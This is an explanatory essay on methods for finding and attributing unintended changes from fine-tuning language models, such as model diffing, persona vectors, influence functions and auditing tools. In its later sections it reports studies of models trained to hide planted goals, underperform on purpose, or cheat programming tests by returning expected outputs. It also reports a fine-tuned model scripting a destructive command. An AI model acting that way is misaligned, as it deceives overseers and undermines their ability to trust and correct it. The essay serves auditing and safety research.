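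A team needs several neutral runs to know whether its own model's shift is unusual, because the effects of ordinary fine-tuning vary from run to run. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured 121 fine-tuned versions of one model and 92 of another, trained on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. In many categories of harm, the variation between versions was larger than the average shift. On copyright, the versions of both models became safer on average.

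The neutral data should also closely match the original. Domingues and colleagues' controls used the same prompts, settings and seed as the harmful versions and differed only in the answers. Without that match, a difference could come from the subject or length of the examples.

Shuffling the labels gives each question another question's answer. The training data keeps the same format and mix of answers, but the model can't learn which answer belongs to which question. If correct labels raise a score by 12 points and shuffled labels raise it by 9, only about 3 points depend on the labels being right. Random rewards apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, and in the coin-toss experiment they reproduced most of Qwen's apparent gain in mathematics.

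A model can still learn something from shuffled labels. If 90% of the answers in a dataset about whether numbers are prime are "yes", a model trained on shuffled copies will learn to say yes, and would do very well on a test containing only primes. The control exposes this kind of gain because the model trained on shuffled labels shows it too. Shuffling can also check an analysis. Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether activations before fine-tuning predicted harmful answers afterwards, and found that randomly reassigning the scores was very unlikely to produce such good predictions.

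**Removing part of the data.** If an effect disappears when a team repeats the fine-tuning without the suspected examples, those examples were necessary for it. For a fair comparison, the team also does a run with the same number of random examples removed instead, since a smaller dataset usually changes a model less. An effect that persists is harder to interpret. If 100 examples teach flattery and the team removes 50, the other 50 may be enough to teach it.

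*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts which training examples will cause misalignment and filters them out. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several edited versions of a chat dataset. An auditing model then held 1,500 conversations with each version, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. Filtering reduced the score in conversations of up to 30 turns, but not in a test with only ten turns. In the shorter test, the average score was 0.26 above the original model's 2.67 without filtering and 0.31 above it with filtering. Coverage in that test was uneven, so the researchers interpret this as no effect rather than harm. The result of a removal experiment can therefore depend on how long the test conversations are.

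### Pairing runs on the same scenario

Scenarios in a behavioural test vary widely in how strongly they elicit misbehaviour. Pairing removes much of this variation by subtracting the base model's score on each scenario from the fine-tuned model's score on the same scenario.

Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios. Testing each model on a different set of 100 scenarios gives a standard error of 0.28 for the difference between their averages. Testing both on the same 100 scenarios reduces it to 0.13, which is small enough to detect a true shift of 0.3 that would otherwise be hard to distinguish from noise.

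Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used paired comparisons to investigate a side effect of fine-tuning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict its own behaviour, for example whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. This goal did not require worse conduct, but the fine-tuned versions received more concerning scores in audits. The researchers compared 13 versions with the original model on 100 scenarios, which gave 1,300 paired differences, and then used changes in 29 narrower scores to account for the change in the overall score.

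Together, the narrower scores explained 87% of the variation in how concerning the conversations became. Cooperation with human misuse had the strongest association. With the other 28 scores held fixed, a one standard deviation rise in that score went with a 0.68 standard deviation rise in the overall score. Unprompted deception of the user came next, at 0.23.

That describes the side effect more than it explains it. The same judge gave the narrow and the overall scores, so some agreement between them was inevitable. All 13 versions were also compared against the same 100 conversations with the original model, so an odd score in one of those conversations affects 13 differences. Zeng and colleagues resampled the 1,300 differences as if they were independent, which probably makes their intervals too narrow.

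Pairing also can't keep a whole conversation the same for both models, because the auditing model adapts to the replies it gets. In one scenario, a file of employee records contained a destructive command. The original model scored 1, and a fine-tuned version scored 2. When the auditor could also read each model's own account of what might make it misbehave, the fine-tuned version wrote a script that would run the command and scored 9, while the original still scored 1. The apparent effect of fine-tuning in this scenario therefore depended on what information the auditor had about each model.

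### Influence functions

Removing training examples one at a time would show what each contributed, but it would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let θ be the trained weights, *n* the number of examples, *L* the training loss and *m* the behaviour of interest. Removing example *z* changes *m* by approximately

$$\frac1n\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

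The last factor is how strongly the example pushes the weights. *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, so dividing by it moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flat. The first gradient converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

We can check the approximation on a model with a single weight. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 would lower the average by 0.9, but the average would actually fall by 1.0. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be negligible.

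Influence estimates are less reliable for neural networks. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), compared predicted changes in a test image's loss with the actual changes after removing training examples and retraining. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.86. That is accurate enough to rank the examples that may be responsible, but the method is much harder to apply to a language model. With 7 billion weights, *H* would have 7 billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it heavily. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, and it considers each example separately. Two duplicates can each appear unimportant because the other remains. Researchers can check the estimates by retraining without the top-ranked group.

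### Persona vectors

The distance between activations doesn't show whether a model moved towards something harmful. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead measure movement in a chosen direction. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They then subtract the average activations for avoiding the trait from the average for showing it, which gives a vector for the trait.

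A team can also use the vector before training. It passes the training responses through the base model and measures how much further they lie along the vector than the responses the model would have written itself. A large difference suggests that the data will strengthen the trait, even if no single example looks like flattery.

In experiments with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the shift along a trait's vector during fine-tuning correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed that trait afterward. Vectors for other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. A trait's own vector therefore predicted it better, but much of the signal was common to several bad traits. The method also requires that someone name the trait in advance and that the model show it when prompted.

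Within those limits, a persona vector can show whether a model has moved towards a trait, such as flattery, or away from it, which KL divergence cannot. Interventions provide evidence that this movement causes the behaviour. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of defences, for example, adding the "evil" vector during training prevented almost all of the broad misalignment.

### Removing a concept during training

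Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Instead of supplying a direction, they delete it. If *v* is a vector of length 1 for an unwanted concept and *h* is the model's activation, training proceeds with

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If the concept lies along the first axis, deleting that direction changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The model can't use the concept while it learns, so training has to fit the examples some other way. After training, the developer stops deleting the direction, and the model runs normally.

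Deleting these concepts during fine-tuning on insecure code reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, without changing the data or hurting performance on the training task. This is fairly direct evidence that the model could learn the narrow task without the broad harm, and that the deleted concepts had helped the harm spread.

Choosing the concepts is difficult because someone has to judge which of the directions found by interpretability tools are undesirable. A concept can also be spread over directions that nobody deleted, or be needed for the task. For example, a model learning to detect fraud probably needs some representation of deceit. Deleting random directions is a useful control because it shows whether the benefit came from deleting the concept or just from making training harder.

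### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction then explains the harmful answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. The developer leaves the instruction out at test time. The insecure-code dataset in which users asked for flawed code worked in much the same way.

In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, inoculation prompting removed about two-fifths of the misaligned answers to unrelated questions and hardly changed behaviour on the trained task. It therefore separated some of the broad effect from the narrow one, but most of the broad effect remained.

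A lower rate can also mean the trait now depends on the prompt, which is the risk Evans described. Any fixed instruction used throughout training might have this effect, whatever it asks for. A developer can check by training another copy with an irrelevant instruction of the same length, then testing both copies with their training prompts, with close paraphrases, and with no prompt.

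## Searching for changes nobody asked for

Controls can show what caused a known change, but they don't help a team find changes that nobody thought to test for. Most benchmarks don't either, because a benchmark measures only what its designers chose. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Pope and colleagues found a case where a fixed test missed many of the changes in a model. They compared a Llama 3 8B model with a copy in which they had overwritten ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard personality test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, showed almost no change. But when both models wrote full answers, the edited one often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also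 more likely to justify harm and deception.

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find out what changed. Some methods compare activations or probabilities, and others need only the models' responses.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that can reveal the subject of narrow training from text that has nothing to do with it. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they then average the difference:

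$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big).$$

Differences that depend on a particular passage mostly cancel out, which leaves whatever fine-tuning added everywhere.

The researchers turn this average into words in two ways. They insert it into a short prompt and record which tokens the model assigns high probability, and they add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the likely tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the multiple made it recommend high-growth stocks.

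The method was tested on 33 models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts. A language model investigator received the method's results and could send five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the altered models. An investigator without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The average difference seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards cake. To check this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with the base model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, so this part of the divergence had been making their predictions somewhat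 worse outside the training subject. In the third, a Gemma model, replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on ordinary text, so the result is unclear.

The method works only when one theme runs through the whole training set. When the researchers added one passage of ordinary text for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker. When they added as many ordinary passages as training examples, the investigator could no longer reliably name the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

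### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of the base and fine-tuned models, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. By default, the method takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, or 30,000 positions. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. It then counts how often each token made these lists and reports the 100 most frequent.

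The method can detect changes that barely affect KL divergence. Suppose fine-tuning raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged. The word's logit rises by 4.6, but the reverse KL at that position is less than 0.0004 nats, which is smaller than the noise that software differences can cause. But if the word's logit rises this way at thousands of unrelated positions, the word will reach the top of the list.

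Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method on models whose training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as altered text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and investigators who had its results described the training more accurately.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide this. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" was near the top of the list, and one claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The words it found depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up a claim about writing probabilities as odds.

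A list of words shows the subject but not what the model does with it. For example, the fifth word on the list was "Kotlin", a programming language, but the claim was that reward models penalise one particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues had the 52 claims when they matched words such as "math" and "population" to them, and an auditor without the claims would have found those words much harder to interpret. The basic method also counts only increases, so it would miss a habit that fine-tuning removed, such as warning users about risks, though swapping the two models in the calculation should reveal it. Both models must share a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

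If a model has learned several subjects, a single list mixes them together. A second version of Diff Mining groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake and code comments, this version separated baking words from programming words. It also found a group of fragments in capital letters that nobody had meant to teach the model. They came from the headings in the training documents.

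### Concepts found in only one model

Researchers use a crosscoder, a small network, to look for changes in a model's internal concepts. It learns a shared dictionary of concepts from the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text. For each concept, it learns one direction in each model's activations. If the base model's direction has a length of zero, the concept appears to be new.

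That conclusion can be wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many concepts that seemed new in a chat-trained version of Gemma 2 2B were already in its base model. The standard method for training crosscoders penalises long directions, which can shrink a concept's base-model direction to zero if the base model uses the concept only weakly. It can also count a concept as new when the base model represents it through a combination of other dictionary entries.

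They largely fixed this by allowing only a limited number of concepts to be active at once, without penalising length. The concepts that remained specific to the chat model included false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. This was an ordinary chat model trained on varied data, so a crosscoder can find interpretable changes where the average activation difference shows almost nothing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends the technique only as a first step for finding differences, followed by rigorous validation.

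### Comparing written responses

Many developers and outside testers can see only a model's responses. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods for this situation. Both start with two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and produce statements such as "model A uses more tables".

In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's activations into simpler features. Features that appear much more often with one model's answers than the other's are candidate differences, and a language model describes them in words.

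Kempf and colleagues tested each statement on 500 new prompts, using a language model to judge whether the two answers differed in the behaviour described. A statement's frequency is the share of prompts on which they differed, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it attributes the behaviour to the right model. Accuracy does not measure whether the answers are correct. For a model trained on risky financial advice, a statement about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts.

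The two methods were about equally accurate overall. The language model usually described behaviour, while the sparse autoencoder often picked out particular words or symbols. Only the language model detected that the financial-advice model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Kempf and colleagues also looked at the tokens where KL divergence between two models was highest, and found mostly formatting.

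A second altered model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this. Both instead reported real side effects of the fine-tuning: the model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or stopped early. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption and that the model never stated it in its answers, so no method that reads only responses could have found it from those answers.

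They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, neither of them altered for the experiment. With both methods, they found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed this. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

### Testing the proposed differences

A language model asked how two sets of answers differ will usually name a difference, even if it is an accident of the sample. Pope and colleagues' system therefore tests each description on answers that were not used to produce it.

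1. The researchers group prompts by subject and collect answers from both models to the same prompts.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference.
3. A second language model sees the proposed difference and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
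4. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether the two models' answers get different scores more consistently than chance would explain.

With 135 proposed differences and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the reported differences should be false.

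To check that the system works, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instructions, using only prompts about the other 35 personas. In each of four runs per persona, at least one reported difference described the right persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a difference that did so. Nearly all the other groups also produced a difference that passed the test, but it usually described a vaguer, related trait. They had chosen personas that show up clearly in writing, so subtler changes would probably be harder to recover.

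They then applied the system to three real changes to Llama models. One model had learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Another had ten facts edited, and the third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposed differences passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 proposed) | Text about people and groups (50 proposed) | Common misconceptions (15 proposed) |
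|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 stayed on topic better, rejected harm more consistently and supported human oversight more often. Pope and colleagues suggest that it learned these behaviors from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning. But they describe the base model only as Llama 3.1 8B. If that was the version without assistant training, almost any assistant data might have produced similar differences.

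The Harry Potter result depended on the prompts. The personality statements revealed no differences, which is evidence that the system doesn't invent them. When asked for text about people and groups, however, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. These effects were mild. If we picked one answer from each model at random, the scores would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance.

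A difference that passes the test helps a reader tell the models apart, but parts of its description may be false. Many descriptions combine tone, content and attitude, and only some of these may help the reader do so. The system also looks at typical answers, so it can miss rare failures.

### Asking the model what changed

Simply asking a fine-tuned model how it has changed works poorly without help. To make models better at answering, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, first made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its own behaviour.

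The adapter also worked on some models unlike those it was trained on. When the researchers added it to the model with 52 hidden claims about reward models, it revealed 16 of the resulting behaviours, compared with 2 when they asked the model without it. But it never revealed that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the aim behind all these behaviours.

The adapter also makes models describe behaviours they don't have, usually ones from its own training. In one test, 33.0% of responses from two models trained to underperform on purpose reported behaviour of that kind, but so did 15.8% of responses from models without it. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so a single such report is a reason to investigate but fairly weak evidence.

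In the experiments above, the researchers knew which changes they had planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* tests whether models can report changes that nobody planned. Its researchers graded 213 public fine-tunes of a Qwen and a Gemma model, along with the two originals, on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained adapters to say whether a fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Their own adapter receives the base weights' output and the fine-tuning's contribution separately, so it can compare them.

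The table shows how often each method gave the right answer, including a probe trained on the models' activations.

| Test | Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Commonest answer every time | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| | Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| | Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| | New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| New models, new categories | Commonest answer every time | 48.4% | 51.0% |
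| | Asking the model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| | Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| | New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the models directly did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter was the best method in all four comparisons, but on Gemma models in new categories it beat a fixed answer by less than one percentage point. On new categories in models it had already seen, it did much better than a fixed answer, although the probe beat it on Gemma.

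At best, a developer with a new fine-tune faces the same conditions as the table's first test. An adapter that is right 60% to 73% of the time could help decide which of many models to examine first, but it can't replace the safety tests. Unlike the probe, the adapter can also produce a longer account of what changed, and these accounts were better than those the models produced without it.

### From altered models to ordinary fine-tunes

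Most of these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, often called model organisms, because scoring a method requires knowing the right answer. But few developers train a model only on one narrow topic, such as cake recipes, and the way a model acquires a behaviour affects how easy that behaviour is to find.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and had an automated investigator examine them with different tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of it and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter raised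 the investigator's average on this benchmark to 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for one of their own tools, so the adapter's lead may be small.

Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer either. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never suspected cheating.

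In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used seven training methods to teach small models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how such a tool can be trained using only a base model and then used to examine models fine-tuned from it.

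| How the model acquired the quirk | Oracle's success rate |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learning from the answers of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The second row most closely matches how an unplanned habit might arise, because the quirk was part of a large, varied training set from the start. It was among the hardest cases for most of the tools. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks were simpler than deception or flattery, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models.

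Mixing in unrelated data had a less predictable effect than the activation study found. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's strength constant. In the activation study, some models also learned the false facts less well when their training data was diluted, so the trace may have faded partly because the behaviour was weaker. Adding unrelated text is therefore not a reliable way to make an altered model resemble an ordinary fine-tune.

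I trust the success rates on narrow models as a guide to other narrow models, but I expect lower rates on ordinary fine-tunes. Response-based methods have the better record on ordinary fine-tunes, since they found changes in Gemini that a simple count confirmed. Researchers can check the differences a method reports, but they can't count the ones it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an ordinary fine-tune changed the model. If a method finds no unintended changes, that is only weak evidence that there were none.

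### Deciding whether a change is welcome

After confirming a difference, a team still has to decide whether the new behaviour is better, worse or neutral. Gemini's extra tables might help someone comparing phone contracts but annoy someone listening to the answer through a speaker. A 68-token answer could be easier to read than a 496-token one, or it could leave out an important warning. To decide, the team has to specify who will use the model and for what, then grade both models' answers, using people or a suitable test, on prompts where the difference appears.

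The number of confirmed differences doesn't show whether fine-tuning improved a model. Learning from DeepSeek-R1 produced 108 differences on the personality statements, and most of the themes that Pope and colleagues drew from them look like improvements. Editing ten facts produced only 41 differences, but they included a greater readiness to justify harm. Frequency can also mislead. Harmful financial advice appeared on 3.4% of prompts and the difference in Gemini's tables on 11.4%, but the advice matters far more.

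For the adapters that answer "safer" or "riskier", people made this judgement earlier, when they chose the 13 categories and the grading rules. Those rules score only how far a model complies with harmful requests, so a fine-tune that refused everything would count as safer.
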